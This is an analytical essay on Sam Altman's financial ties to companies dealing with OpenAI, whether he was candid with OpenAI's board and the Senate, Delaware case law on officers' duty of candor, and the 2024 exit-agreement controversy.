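The best public list of Altman's holdings is an exhibit that Musk's lawyer Steven Molo showed the jury on 12 May 2026. It covered nine companies that had done business with OpenAI and gave the value of Altman's stakes at the end of 2025. The stakes were worth more than $2 billion in total, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). The table includes five of the nine companies, along with three others that often come up in discussions of his conflicts.

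| Company | Altman's stake or role | Dealings with OpenAI | Disclosure or recusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helion (fusion power) | About a third of the company, worth $1.65 billion; chairman until March 2026 | Agreements on future power in 2024 and March 2026 | Disclosed to the board; he says he recused himself |
| Stripe (payments) | $633 million | Business partner | His general statement only |
| Retro Biosciences (anti-aging drugs) | $258 million | Business partner | His general statement only |
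| Reddit (social media) | Over $600 million when it went public in 2024; sold by the end of 2025 | $200 million data deal in May 2024 | He took part in the talks; he says the board had to approve the terms |
| Cerebras (AI chips) | $3.2 million | $10 billion computing deal | His general statement only |
| Oklo (nuclear fission) | Chairman until April 2025; reportedly held up to 8.2% | Possible power supplier | Reportedly left the board because of the conflict |
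| Rain AI (AI chips) | Investor | Agreed by 2023 to sell OpenAI $51 million of chips | Not established |
| Tools for Humanity (identity checks by eye scan) | Co-founder | Not on the court list | Not established |

The "general statement" is Altman's testimony, reported by The Mendocino Voice, that he had disclosed all his conflicts and stepped out of deals when necessary. The details on Oklo come from Ithildin's *Sam Altman*, an unsigned compilation, and are less reliable than the court exhibit. The other four companies on the exhibit were the software makers Lattice and Software Applications, the device maker Humane, and Formation Bio, which uses AI to develop drugs.

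A large deal does not necessarily create a large conflict of interest. The Cerebras contract was worth $10 billion, but Altman's stake in the company was about $3 million, or a tenth of one percent of the holdings Molo listed. Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a hostile Chinese article based largely on American press reports, says the stake's value rose more than sixfold in the next six months. That would make it worth about $20 million, which is small next to his stake in Helion. He should still have disclosed it, but it is hard to believe that he would choose OpenAI's chips to help a $3 million investment when he had well over a billion dollars in Helion.

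A list of contracts can miss potential conflicts of interest. Altman co-founded Tools for Humanity to help people prove online that they are human, and demand for that probably grows as AI systems get better at imitating people. OpenAI's progress could therefore benefit the company without any contract between them. Boards rarely ask anyone to recuse himself over such a general connection, because it would affect almost every decision he makes, but they can still ask him to disclose it.

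### What could have worried the board in 2023?

According to Business Today, the Journal reported that directors in November 2023 were uneasy about how little they knew about Altman's startup investments. Some of those who voted to remove him felt that without proper disclosures they could not tell how he might gain from deals he was pursuing for OpenAI. The Journal did not name these directors in the passages Business Today summarized. Toner's four public examples of Altman's lack of candor include the OpenAI Startup Fund but none of his personal investments.

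In Business Today's account, the directors' unease about Altman's investments was one worry among several, and the board did not cite it when announcing his removal. Some later accounts give this concern more weight than the evidence supports. In a letter to Altman on 8 May 2026, the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote that the board had asked him to step down because of the "little they knew" about his investments. The committee also misdescribed the removal, since the board dismissed Altman rather than asking him to step down.

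The directors did have reason to worry. By the end of 2023, OpenAI had agreed to buy chips from Rain AI, a startup Altman had backed. Altman also testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal. GeekWire reported that he had put $375 million into Helion in 2021, three quarters of its funding round that year.

Zilis, a director at the time, gave the jury the only detailed account from the board's side. She said Altman and Brockman disclosed their interests in Helion and did not vote on the proposal, but she cited it as one of the incidents that made her doubt Altman's candor. Local News Matters reported that she called it "super out of left field" and a "major bet on a speculative technology", and said it gave her a bad feeling in the pit of her stomach.

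Zilis's complaint does not really fit the charge of a lack of candor. If Altman told the directors about his stake and stayed out of the vote, he did what a board normally asks. Zilis seems to have suspected that he proposed the deal because of his investment, which would be a reason to vote against it or to doubt his judgment. She may have had other reasons to think he had not been candid about Helion, but none appears in the reports of her testimony. Her testimony on disclosure helps Altman more because of her ties to Musk.

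The directors' reported complaint can still be true. Altman could have disclosed his interest whenever a deal reached the board without giving the directors a full list of his holdings. They could then judge the deals they saw, but he could pursue many others without a board vote, and they could not check those for conflicts themselves. He had also invested in hundreds of startups, too many for anyone to remember, and the Journal put his holdings at $2.8 billion or more in 2024, according to Quartz.

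The missing list counts against his candor mainly if the directors had asked for one. Many companies have directors and officers fill in a questionnaire about outside interests every year. If OpenAI did this and Altman left out Rain AI or Cerebras, the directors had a strong case that he had withheld information. If nobody asked, the failure was mostly the board's, although a chief executive with so many investments might have been expected to offer one. The House committee requested OpenAI's conflict policies going back to 2015, which should show what was required of him.

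### Did Altman mislead the Senate?

Altman told the Senate Judiciary Committee in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. At the trial three years later, Molo challenged him for not mentioning an indirect interest. Altman confirmed under oath that he has one through Y Combinator, Bloomberg reported. In his September 2026 interview he called it a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" from an old Y Combinator investment.

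Altman's statement to the Senate was accurate if "equity" means shares he owned himself. Someone whose pension fund holds Microsoft shares would not normally claim to own part of Microsoft. But Altman has often said since then that he has no "direct" equity, which is a narrower claim. Including the word "direct" in 2023 would have made his statement plainly true, and might have led a senator to ask about indirect equity.

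Altman told senators at the hearing that "I'm doing this because I love it", and a listener would naturally have concluded that he had no financial interest in OpenAI. He had one through Y Combinator, so his answer was incomplete. Showing that he lied would require evidence that he had this interest in mind and meant to hide it. He had run Y Combinator and very likely knew about the investment, but he may have thought it too small to mention.

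No dollar figure for the interest has emerged. A "tiny" interest could mean 0.001% of OpenAI, worth about $8.5 million at the 2026 valuation, or 0.01%, worth about $85 million. OpenAI was worth far less in 2023. For someone with billions of dollars in other investments, a stake of that size was probably too small to change how a reasonable listener would judge him.

Altman's omission of his other holdings was more misleading than his silence about Y Combinator. By the time of the hearing, he had recommended a deal between OpenAI and Helion, in which he had invested hundreds of millions of dollars. Knowing this would have been much more useful to a senator trying to judge whether he could profit from OpenAI's decisions. But holding shares in OpenAI's possible suppliers is different from holding equity in OpenAI, and nothing in the accounts of the hearing suggests that anyone asked about suppliers.

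The episode is only loosely connected to the board's charge, which concerned what Altman told the directors. It would matter more if he had given them the same unqualified assurance, and Toner says he did, presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. The Y Combinator interest contradicts that claim more directly than his unpaid control of the Startup Fund does, because it was an interest in OpenAI itself. However, there is no public evidence that he concealed it from the directors or that they complained about it in 2023.

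### How far did his recusals go?

Molo asked Altman what recusal had meant in practice in his dealings with Helion. Altman answered that it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", GeekWire reported. He said he had been "recused from it on both sides" for the 2024 agreement and had not signed it. He added that OpenAI has never bought power from Helion and that the agreement only gave it the opportunity to do so later.

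Recusal is a real safeguard, but it comes late. An executive can suggest a supplier, praise it and press for a quick answer before the final decision. By his own account, Altman suggested and praised a supplier in 2022. The directors were not experts in fusion, and he had chaired a fusion company since 2015, so they would have found it hard to set his opinion aside even if he left the room for the vote.

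Even with Altman recused "on both sides," OpenAI's negotiators worked for a company he ran, and Helion's worked for a company whose board he chaired. Both groups knew without being told that a deal would please him. Altman also testified that "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI went to securing energy and computing power, and for years he did this while chairing Helion. If he arranged to buy power from one of Helion's competitors, he might reduce OpenAI's future need for Helion, and a recusal limited to Helion's own contracts would not cover that decision.

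Altman used the word "recusal" even more loosely for the Reddit deal, because he took part in the negotiations. Molo said Altman had an "obvious conflict" in leading OpenAI's talks with Reddit, in which he had a large stake. Altman replied that the talks grew out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board had asked him to take part because he knew the most about the matter. He said other people were in the room and the board would approve any final terms. He called this "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal".

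Altman helped negotiate the Reddit deal, so he did not recuse himself in the usual sense. He described disclosing his stake and having others approve the deal, which can work if the directors know about the stake and examine the price. If his account is right, the directors knowingly let him negotiate despite the conflict, and he did not deceive them. They were still taking a risk, because even a well-meaning negotiator could have found it harder to hold out for a lower payment. If his stake was still worth about $600 million, a 10% rise in Reddit's share price would have gained him $60 million. This was also a different board from the one that had dismissed him in 2023.

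The most serious recent test of the safeguards came when Altman proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion. The Journal reported that the deal would have valued Helion at roughly $35 billion, up from $5.4 billion. On paper, Altman's stake would have grown from $1.65 billion to about $10 billion. He took no part in the formal decision. Employees who reviewed the proposal doubted Helion's technology, and some avoided an internal channel about it because they feared their messages might end up in court.

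OpenAI turned the investment down, which is good evidence that people at the company could refuse Altman, at least on a proposal this large. But the proposed price is hard to defend. Helion then sought a smaller sum at a valuation of $15 billion. Wallstreetcn reported that Helion was valued at $15.5 billion in June 2026, when Thrive Capital, a firm close to Altman, invested. At $15 billion, the shares OpenAI would have bought for $500 million were worth about $214 million. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's backing might have made Helion more valuable. Altman may also have sincerely believed in the higher figure, as he had invested much of his own fortune in the company.

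OpenAI signed a separate agreement giving it the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's power by 2035, roughly the output of 25 Hoover Dams. That right may cost OpenAI little if Helion never builds the plants, but it already benefits Helion, which has cited the agreement in talks with potential investors. The agreement could make Altman richer even if it does OpenAI no harm, so directors should ask what he gains as well as whether OpenAI loses. Altman left Helion's board in March 2026 to let the companies explore partnerships, according to a Helion spokesperson. He kept his shares, so the financial conflict remains.

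Business Today's summary also reports that Altman asked SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, to back Helion while SoftBank was finalizing a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. Recusal at OpenAI would not have covered this request, because OpenAI was not a party to the Helion deal and its directors had nothing to vote on. But SoftBank might have wanted to please Altman because it was negotiating with him, and he might have felt he owed it something in return. The account is anonymous and includes no evidence of such a bargain. If it is accurate, Altman should have told OpenAI's directors before he asked.

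Altman also proposed in 2025 that OpenAI buy or take control of Stoke Space, a rocket maker partly owned by his family's investment office. People close to OpenAI said those talks had ended. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it was backing Merge Labs, a startup Altman helped found to link brains directly to computers. He sits on its board but reportedly has no equity, so his conflict there comes more from divided loyalty than from a financial interest.

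These deals show that Altman kept proposing business between OpenAI and his own companies after the board had dismissed him and newspapers had repeatedly written about his conflicts. They don't show what he told the directors in 2023. He may have had little regard for the concern, or he may have thought that disclosure and recusal had resolved it, and on Helion, at least, he can point to a proposal that OpenAI rejected.

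### Who can check?

The board that took over after Altman's return tightened its conflict policy and set up an audit committee to review directors' and officers' interests. It has never published the details, so outsiders cannot tell whether Altman must report every holding or only those he considers relevant, or who counts as having no stake in a deal. Evidence at the trial showed that Brockman owns shares in two startups Altman backed and a percentage of Altman's family fund. Someone with those interests should not approve Altman's deals. Brockman stayed out of the Helion vote, but the directors would have needed to know about the family fund to judge whether he should sit out other votes.

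Ten Republican state attorneys general wrote to the SEC on 12 May 2026, asking it to examine OpenAI's filings closely before the company sells shares to the public. They argued that state pension funds would be "forced buyers" of the stock once it joined the pooled funds they invest in, and that investors needed a public record of conflicts and executives' transactions, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026). They had not found that Altman broke any law.

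OpenAI has since filed confidentially for a share offering, which lets the SEC review a draft before the public sees it. In *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, Chang (2026) expected the filing to bring closer scrutiny of Altman's portfolio. Wallstreetcn, citing leaked figures, reported that 45% of OpenAI's first-quarter spending went to related parties, meaning people and companies with close ties to the business. That group includes Microsoft, which sells OpenAI computing power, so the figure does not measure how much went to companies Altman owns.

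The public version of the filing should be more useful, because a company selling shares in the United States has to describe sizable transactions in which its executives have a material interest. It may take a while to appear, since Altman has ruled out a listing in 2026. It will also focus on recent years and may contain nothing about what he told the directors before November 2023. The old board's minutes and any disclosure forms Altman signed would be better evidence of that.

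## What does the law require a chief executive to tell the board?

Delaware law governs what Altman had to tell the directors, because OpenAI's founders incorporated the nonprofit there. It imposes a duty of candor on corporate officers, who must give the board the material information it needs and must not mislead it. Minutes and disclosure forms could show what Altman told the directors. However, they could dismiss him without showing that he had broken this duty, and their statement did not accuse him of breaking any law.

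### Officers have the same duties as directors

Directors and officers are fiduciaries, which means the law requires them to act for someone else's benefit. They owe the corporation a duty of care, which means informing themselves and paying proper attention, and a duty of loyalty, which means putting its interests ahead of their own.

Delaware's Supreme Court had long implied that officers owe the same duties as directors, and first said so explicitly in *Gantler v. Stephens* (Jacobs, 2009). Shareholders of First Niles, a bank's parent company, alleged that its directors put the company up for sale in 2004 and received three bids, but that the chief executive, William Stephens, wanted to keep it independent. They said one bidder withdrew after not receiving records it needed to check before buying, and Stephens told the other directors about the problem only afterwards. They also said the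 board later rejected another bidder's offer by four votes to one, without discussing it.

The trial judge dismissed the lawsuit, but the Supreme Court revived it. The justices held that officers owe the same duties as directors, mainly because Delaware decisions going back to 1939 had treated the two alike. They also thought it reasonable to infer that Stephens had stalled the bidder to protect his own position, since the bidder had written that it would replace the whole board. Altman was both an officer and a director, so under this ruling he owed OpenAI the same duties of loyalty and care in either role.

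Some lawyers think the court was wrong to equate officers' duties with directors' duties. A commentator for the law firm Allen Matkins argues that officers' duties should come from the law of agency, because officers are the corporation's agents and directors are not. He credits this point to the law professor Deborah DeMott. This matters here because agents have a specific duty to keep the people they work for informed.

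According to the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, an agent must make a reasonable effort to tell his principal, the person or body he acts for, certain facts that he knows or should know. These are facts he has reason to know the principal would want and facts that are material to his work. He does not have to pass on a fact if doing so would violate a superior duty to someone else.

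The Model Business Corporation Act, a template that many states have adopted but Delaware has not, has a narrower rule. It requires officers to tell their superior or the board information about the company's affairs that falls within their job and that they know is material to the recipient. They must also report serious violations of law and breaches of duty. A chief executive who didn't report something because he didn't realize directors would care about it could comply with the Model Act and still violate the Restatement's rule. Neither text binds Delaware's judges, although they consult the Restatement.

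### Reporting warning signs

In 2023, a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's extended officers' duties. Stockholders sued David Fairhurst, the company's head of human resources from 2015 to 2019. According to JD Supra, they alleged that he had failed to deal with harassment, promoted a culture that tolerated it, and committed it himself. They argued that he should have reported the warning signs, or "red flags", to his superiors.

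Delaware courts had recognized a duty of oversight only for directors until the Court of Chancery extended it to officers in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023). The court did so partly because a board gets timely information only if the people who run the company day to day pass it on. The judge also relied on precedent, agency law and the need to hold officers accountable, according to Young Conaway's *Distressed Governance Tracker* (2023).

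An officer must report credible information that the company may be breaking the law, as Latham & Watkins' *Delaware Chancery Court Extends Oversight Duties to Non Director Corporate Officers* explains. The duty generally covers only the officer's own area of responsibility. That limit would help a head of human resources who missed an accounting fraud, but it would do little to protect a chief executive, who is responsible for the whole company.

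Nobody proved the allegations against Fairhurst in that case. The Delaware Court of Chancery's later *Order Granting Dismissal Under Rule 23.1* ended the claim because the stockholders had not first asked McDonald's board to pursue it. The duty to report red flags is also narrower than a general duty to keep directors up to date, since a red flag is a sign of wrongdoing. Among the complaints about Altman, his reported silence about Microsoft's unapproved test of GPT-4 comes closest to a failure to report a red flag, though skipping an internal safety approval is not necessarily illegal.

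### Hiding facts from the board

The leading Delaware case on deceiving a board, *Mills Acquisition Co. v. Macmillan, Inc.* (Justice Moore, 1989), concerns the 1988 auction of Macmillan, a large publisher. The investment firm KKR and companies controlled by the media owner Robert Maxwell reached the final rounds. Macmillan's chief executive, Edward Evans, and its president, William Reilly, wanted KKR to win because they were to take part in its buyout.

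On the evening of 26 September, Maxwell offered $89 a share in cash, and KKR offered cash and debt securities that it valued at $89.50 a share. Evans, with Reilly beside him, called KKR and revealed Maxwell's bid. KKR then raised its offer. At the next day's board meeting, the banker running the auction told the directors that both sides had received the same information. Evans and Reilly knew this was false and said nothing. The directors accepted KKR's bid, along with an option for KKR to buy several Macmillan businesses, which effectively ended the auction. They found out about the call only because KKR disclosed it in a public filing.

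The Supreme Court struck down the option and called the executives' silence "a fraud upon the board". Directors may rely in good faith on what officers tell them, and they assume it is accurate and complete. The court reasoned that judges should not defer to a board's decision when people who stood to gain from it had deceived the directors.

The court also blamed Macmillan's directors, whom it called "torpid, if not supine", for letting Evans choose the people who ran the auction. But their passivity did not excuse Evans. By the same reasoning, Altman could not defend any deliberate deception by arguing that OpenAI's directors should have asked more questions.

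*Mills* involved a secret phone call and a banker's false assurances. A later case, *City of Fort Myers General Employees' Pension Fund v. Haley*, involved only silence. It concerned the 2016 merger of two consulting and insurance firms, Towers Watson and Willis. Justice Valihura (2020) recounted stockholders' allegations against John Haley, Towers' chief executive, who negotiated the deal and was to run the combined company.

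After the two boards signed, Towers' stockholders objected to the price. Meanwhile, an investment firm that owned about a tenth of Willis sent Haley a proposal for his future pay. It could have earned him more than $140 million in three years, compared with about $24 million under his existing plan. He did not tell his board. He then renegotiated the merger, raising a special dividend for Towers' stockholders from $4.87 to $10 a share. The stockholders argued that the pay proposal gave him a reason to ask for only as much as he needed to get the deal approved.

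The trial judge dismissed the claim because she thought a reasonable director would not have considered the proposal significant. The Supreme Court reversed her 4–1 and held that the stockholders could sue Haley for failing to disclose material information. The majority reasoned that his conflict of interest would have mattered to the board. According to Sherry (2020), in *CEO sold out shareholders for higher post-merger comp, plaintiffs alleged*, the dissenting justice thought the directors already knew enough, because they expected Haley to get a raise.

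In *Gantler*, *McDonald's* and *Haley*, the judges were deciding only whether each lawsuit could proceed, so they assumed the plaintiffs' allegations were true. These rulings show what would count as a breach if proved. In *Mills*, the court relied on documents and the trial judge's findings, so that ruling is better evidence of how judges react to actual deception.

### What counts as material?

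A fact is material if a reasonable person making the decision would probably consider it important. When a board asks stockholders to vote, a fact is material if it would have significantly changed the overall mix of information available to them. Stockholders do not have to show that they would have voted differently. In *Haley*, the equivalent question was whether a reasonable director would have considered the pay proposal significant when evaluating the merger.

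The second test is less settled because, as the law firm Morris James points out, few cases deal with what directors must tell one another. It can also be hard to apply. In *Haley*, six judges, including the trial judge, considered whether the pay proposal was material, and they split four to two.

A court can reject a board's own view of whether information was material. When Macmillan's directors learned about the phone call, they decided it was immaterial because both sides had been able to bid again. The Supreme Court disagreed, because Evans had revealed the price and form of Maxwell's bid. A judge considering OpenAI would therefore not have to accept either Toner's view that the ChatGPT launch was important or Taylor and Summers's suggestion that it was a minor research project.

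### Silence, half-truths and false statements

What an accuser has to prove depends on how the officer misled the board.

| | Example from the cases | What would make it a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Haley did not mention his pay proposal | The fact was material and he had a duty to volunteer it |
| Half-truth | First Niles's directors told stockholders they had rejected an offer "after careful deliberations", but had allegedly not discussed it | The statement was misleading without the missing fact |
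| False statement | Macmillan's banker said both bidders had received identical information | The speaker knew it was untrue, or was seriously careless about whether it was true |

Silence is usually harder to prosecute than a half-truth, because no chief executive can report everything. Jacobs wrote that directors do not have to tell stockholders everything, but that once they partly describe an event they must describe it fairly and in full. Although that rule concerns stockholders, a judge would probably expect at least as much of an officer speaking to his own board, which relies on him far more.

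An executive who misinforms the board by honest mistake can still have failed in the duty of care. Before the auction, Macmillan's managers had given their directors an inaccurate and unflattering picture of another possible buyer. The trial judge criticized the managers even if they had believed what they said, because they had made no effort to inform the board accurately. Likewise, if Altman misreported a safety approval in good faith, he could still have been at fault for not checking.

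### What changes at a nonprofit?

Delaware's corporation statute also covers nonprofits, so the same basic duties should apply to OpenAI's officers. The main difference is the purpose of those duties. According to Piedmont Exedra, David Schizer, a law professor testifying for Musk, told the jury in May 2026 that a nonprofit's directors owe it care, loyalty and fidelity to its mission, and that it has no owners whose profits they must pursue.

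OpenAI's nonprofit mission probably changes which facts are material. Towers' directors needed to know about Haley's pay because it could affect what their stockholders received. OpenAI's directors were responsible for the nonprofit's mission, so they might need to know about a skipped safety review even if it cost the company nothing. Schizer testified that safety was a core part of that mission and that it was unacceptable for Altman not to give the board complete and reliable information.

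Schizer testified about the customary practices of nonprofits, not Delaware law, and he assumed that Musk's lawyers would prove their version of events. He estimated that he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 from the case. OpenAI's expert John Coates, a Harvard law professor, said Schizer was repeatedly in error or "flatly wrong". But the disagreements ABC7 News reported were about whether the nonprofit got a fair deal from Microsoft and its own subsidiary. Schizer's view that a board needs reliable information from its chief executive is hardly controversial, and the cases support it.

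Enforcement also differs. Stockholders brought the First Niles, Towers and McDonald's cases, but OpenAI's nonprofit has no stockholders. Its board could sue an officer, or a state attorney general could step in to protect the charity. The directors who took over after Altman's return had little reason to sue the chief executive they had just reinstated, so the lack of any such lawsuit is weak evidence that he complied with his duties.

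### Dismissing a chief executive

A board can replace an officer without proving a breach of duty. Under Delaware's statute, a corporation's bylaws and board determine how officers are chosen and how long they serve. Boards can normally dismiss a chief executive because they dislike the strategy, want someone with different skills or no longer trust what he tells them. An employment contract may entitle him to compensation, but it does not usually entitle him to keep the job. OpenAI's bylaws also let a majority of directors remove Altman from his seat on the board.

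McDonald's directors dismissed the chief executive after learning of his inappropriate relationship with a subordinate, but did so "without cause", meaning they did not formally rely on misconduct to end his contract. Stockholders sued the directors over this as well. Sherry (2023) reported that the judge found the complaint did not show any breach of duty in dismissing him that way.

Judges also start from the business judgment rule, a presumption that directors acted in good faith, on an informed basis and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. Someone challenging Altman's dismissal would have had to overcome that presumption. Proving that he had been truthful would not have been enough, because the directors could have been honestly mistaken about him. Schizer went somewhat further, testifying that it is appropriate for a nonprofit's board to discharge a chief executive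 if it decides that person is not advancing the mission.

The weakest part of the directors' position was that they had not informed themselves well enough. They did not put their evidence to Altman or check important parts of Sutskever's memo. Delaware law lets directors rely in good faith on reports from officers and employees, so relying on the memo was not improper in itself. But Moore warned that such reliance does not replace the board's own oversight in a matter as important as selling the company, and choosing who runs it is arguably as important.

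Witnesses at the trial said the board had followed bad legal advice when it fired Altman. Experts thought poor governance was the more likely explanation, according to Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say*. Both criticisms concern how the directors used their power to remove him. WilmerHale accepted that the decision was within the board's discretion.

The board's statement that Altman was "not consistently candid" did not have to meet any legal standard. A chief executive can be less open than his directors want without breaking the law, and they are free to replace him for that. The phrase also proves nothing about Altman's legal liability, because the directors never had to say which facts he withheld, whether those facts were material, or what he intended.

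### Would the allegations amount to a breach?

No court has ruled on whether Altman breached a duty to OpenAI's board, and Musk's lawsuit did not ask one to. The cases suggest which facts would matter in a claim over the Startup Fund, ChatGPT's launch or Altman's alleged remark about McCauley.

Altman controlled the OpenAI Startup Fund, and the outside directors apparently did not know this. Under *Mills*, an officer's duty of candor covers material information about decisions from which the officer may benefit personally. In that case, Evans wanted KKR to win the auction and Haley stood to earn a large sum. There is no evidence that the fund paid Altman anything, which makes disloyalty harder to show.

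If Altman had a hidden right to fees or profits from the fund, he could not answer by showing that the fund had done OpenAI no harm, because Delaware's rule against officers profiting from their position does not require proof that the company lost money. Without such a right, the best argument against him would be that he knew the directors thought OpenAI owned the fund, which made his alleged assurance that he had no financial interest in OpenAI a half-truth.

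Identifying a decision that the omission affected would also help an accuser. Macmillan's directors were choosing between bids, and Towers' board had a merger under negotiation. If OpenAI's directors approved benefits for companies in the fund, or let Altman vote on something because they believed he had no outside interests, his control of the fund could well have been material. If no decision involved the fund, the accuser would have to rely on an agent's more general duty to tell his principal what it would want to know. Altman would have a good defense if the company's lawyers had explained the arrangement to the board in 2021.

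The claim that Altman kept **ChatGPT's launch** from the directors is legally the weakest of the three. He gained nothing personally by not telling them, they had no vote on the launch, and releasing a chatbot was not a sign of wrongdoing. A judge would also have to consider how important the launch seemed beforehand, when OpenAI's own staff expected few users.

Altman's silence about the launch could still be a breach if the directors had asked to hear about releases, because he would have known what his principal wanted. It could also be a breach if safety staff had objected and he kept the launch quiet so that the board would not intervene, because he would have been using his control of information to avoid oversight. There is no public evidence of either.

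The directors' complaints after the launch may matter more legally than the launch itself, because from then on Altman knew what his principal wanted to hear about.

**The alleged remark about McCauley.** Altman allegedly told another director that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, when McCauley had not said so. If he knew the claim was untrue, this would probably be the clearest breach of the three. Moore wrote that fiduciaries may not use superior knowledge "to mislead others in the performance of their own fiduciary obligations". Those obligations include deciding who should sit on the board, and a colleague's opinion would be material to that decision for many directors.

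Altman's possible motive would not be enough by itself to support the claim. Toner's departure could have strengthened his control, but *Gantler* warns judges to be cautious about inferring disloyalty just because a decision would help someone stay in power. The plaintiffs there also needed to point to specific conduct, such as the missing records. Here, that conduct would be the false statement, so the claim would probably fail if Altman had misunderstood McCauley or was only predicting her vote.

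Toner kept her seat until after Altman's dismissal, so the alleged attempt to remove her failed. In *Mills*, the court could cancel the option that the deceived directors had granted. Even if a judge found that Altman had lied about McCauley, the judge would have no board decision to cancel, and OpenAI might struggle to prove any loss.

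## Have later controversies at OpenAI supported the charge?

Later events have considerably influenced public opinion of the charge that Altman misled the old board, though any legal claim to that effect would depend on what he told its members before 17 November 2023. Since his return, OpenAI has been in disputes over departing employees' shares, an actress's voice, a promise to its safety researchers and its answers to Congress. Critics have cited several of these as signs that the directors were right.

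Most of the later controversies are poor evidence about Altman's candor. The best evidence is the exit agreements, because Altman said he had not known about terms that appeared in documents he had signed, but this does not show that he lied.

### What would count as support?

A later event supports the charge only if it concerns what Altman knew and said, and would have been less likely had he been candid. Unpopular decisions usually meet neither condition, because an honest chief executive can also close a safety team or dismiss researchers, and do so openly. An email showing that Altman knew something he had denied knowing would clearly meet both.

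Statements by OpenAI are harder to classify. A company can mislead the public because its chief executive ordered it, because he knew and allowed it, or because a marketing team exaggerated without his knowledge. Altman is responsible for the company in all three cases, but only the first two bear on his honesty.

A later controversy that supports the charge can at most make it more believable that Altman had misled people before. It cannot show that the directors judged well on the evidence they had in 2023. The later complaints also come from employees, an actress, mathematicians and members of Congress, while the board complained about how he dealt with the board. The main evidence from named sources about his dealings with the board since his return is favorable to him, with Taylor and Summers calling him "highly forthcoming". The testimony that former directors and executives gave in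 2026 is not corroboration from later events either, because they were describing what happened before the dismissal.

### The exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that people leaving OpenAI had to sign an agreement that barred them from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it, according to the passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that OpenAI told employees they would lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, if they refused to sign.

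Altman answered on X a day after the Vox story. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that the provision should not have been in any of its documents. He called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running the company, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

Vox then obtained company documents. Gizmodo reported that Altman, Jason Kwon and Diane Yoon, the former head of personnel, had signed some of the provisions that let the company take back equity. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had reportedly signed the restrictive nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI had given some departing employees only a week to accept the terms or forfeit their equity.

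The most explicit document was a separation letter telling employees with vested units that they were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them. Kwon and Yoon signed that letter, according to a Vox passage that the blogger Hasnain quotes. Altman signed other papers, which gave the company broad powers over employees' equity. He could have signed those without noticing what they allowed, whereas anyone who signed the letter could see the threat in a single sentence.

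Altman's signature is still evidence that he knew about the clause. Suppose he would almost certainly have signed the papers if he knew about it, and had an even chance of signing them if he did not, because chief executives sign many documents that lawyers put in front of them. His signature would then roughly double the odds that he knew, so someone who had thought he was equally likely to have known or not would now put the chance that he knew at about two in three. These figures are invented, and a reader who thinks chief executives study anything to do with equity would put the chance higher. An email in which Altman discussed the clause would be far stronger evidence, since he could hardly have written it without knowing about the clause.

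It is also unclear what he was denying. "This" could mean the clause itself, as Kahn understood it, or the way staff were using it to pressure people who left. The signed papers are mainly evidence about the clause itself. A chief executive might vaguely remember a power to cancel equity but not know that colleagues were giving people a week to sign or lose it.

Altman also did not say when he found out about the provision. Kwon wrote in a message to employees that it dated from 2019 and that his team had caught it about a month earlier, adding that the delay was "on me". So some people at OpenAI knew about the problem for weeks before Vox published. Altman said in his reply that the company was updating its exit paperwork, and he may have learned of the problem when that work began. If so, "I did not know" was true of the earlier years but left out that OpenAI had found the clause and had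 not told the people it affected. Any messages between Kwon's team and Altman in April 2024 would show whether this happened.

About a week after the first report, OpenAI was releasing most former employees from their promises not to criticize the company, and it wrote to them that it had not canceled any vested units and would not do so. No published account contradicts Altman's claim that OpenAI never took anyone's equity. But the threat could work without being carried out, because an employee with most of their savings in OpenAI units had little reason to test it.

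The exit agreements may also explain why few of Altman's former colleagues criticized him by name when the board dismissed him. Until May 2024, a former employee who publicly contradicted him risked losing a great deal of money. Their silence therefore does not necessarily mean they had little to complain about, though the agreements are not evidence of what any particular person would have said.

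Altman's denial is the only statement in these controversies that concerned his own knowledge, that he had an obvious motive to make falsely, and that documents later called into question. It adds some weight to the board's charge, but would add much more if anyone had shown that he read what he signed.

### The former employees' brief

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees with related complaints asked to file an amicus brief, an argument from people who are not parties to a case, in support of Musk's lawsuit. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed it for them, and the signatories included Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Rosie Campbell, who later testified at the trial, according to Slashdot's *Ex-OpenAI Staffers File Amicus Brief Opposing the Company's For-Profit Transition*.

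Most of the brief concerned OpenAI's plan to loosen the nonprofit's control of the business. According to The Decoder, the former employees who signed it said OpenAI had used its nonprofit structure to recruit people who worried about AI safety, some of whom turned down offers from Google or Anthropic. If the recruiters were sincere and OpenAI changed its plans years later, the recruits have a real grievance, but nobody lied to them. To show a lack of candor, the former employees would need evidence that Altman was already planning to abandon the structure while OpenAI was advertising it.

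One signatory, former researcher Todor Markov, went further in a separate declaration, calling Altman "a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees". Fortune (2025) noted that Markov had since joined Anthropic, a competitor.

In his court declaration, Markov stated a conclusion he had drawn about Altman and explained his reasons. OpenAI had made departing staff sign strict agreements to keep their equity, Altman had said he did not know about this, and Vox had then published papers with Altman's signature, eleven months before the declaration. The reported parts of the declaration rely on those papers and do not describe a conversation in which Altman told Markov something untrue. Counting both the exit agreements and the declaration against Altman would therefore count one event twice.

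Markov's account shows how the denial looked from inside the company. He had worked there, knew how its managers behaved, and found Altman's explanation unbelievable. His reaction is stronger evidence than an outsider's, but weaker than a memory of something Altman said to him would be.

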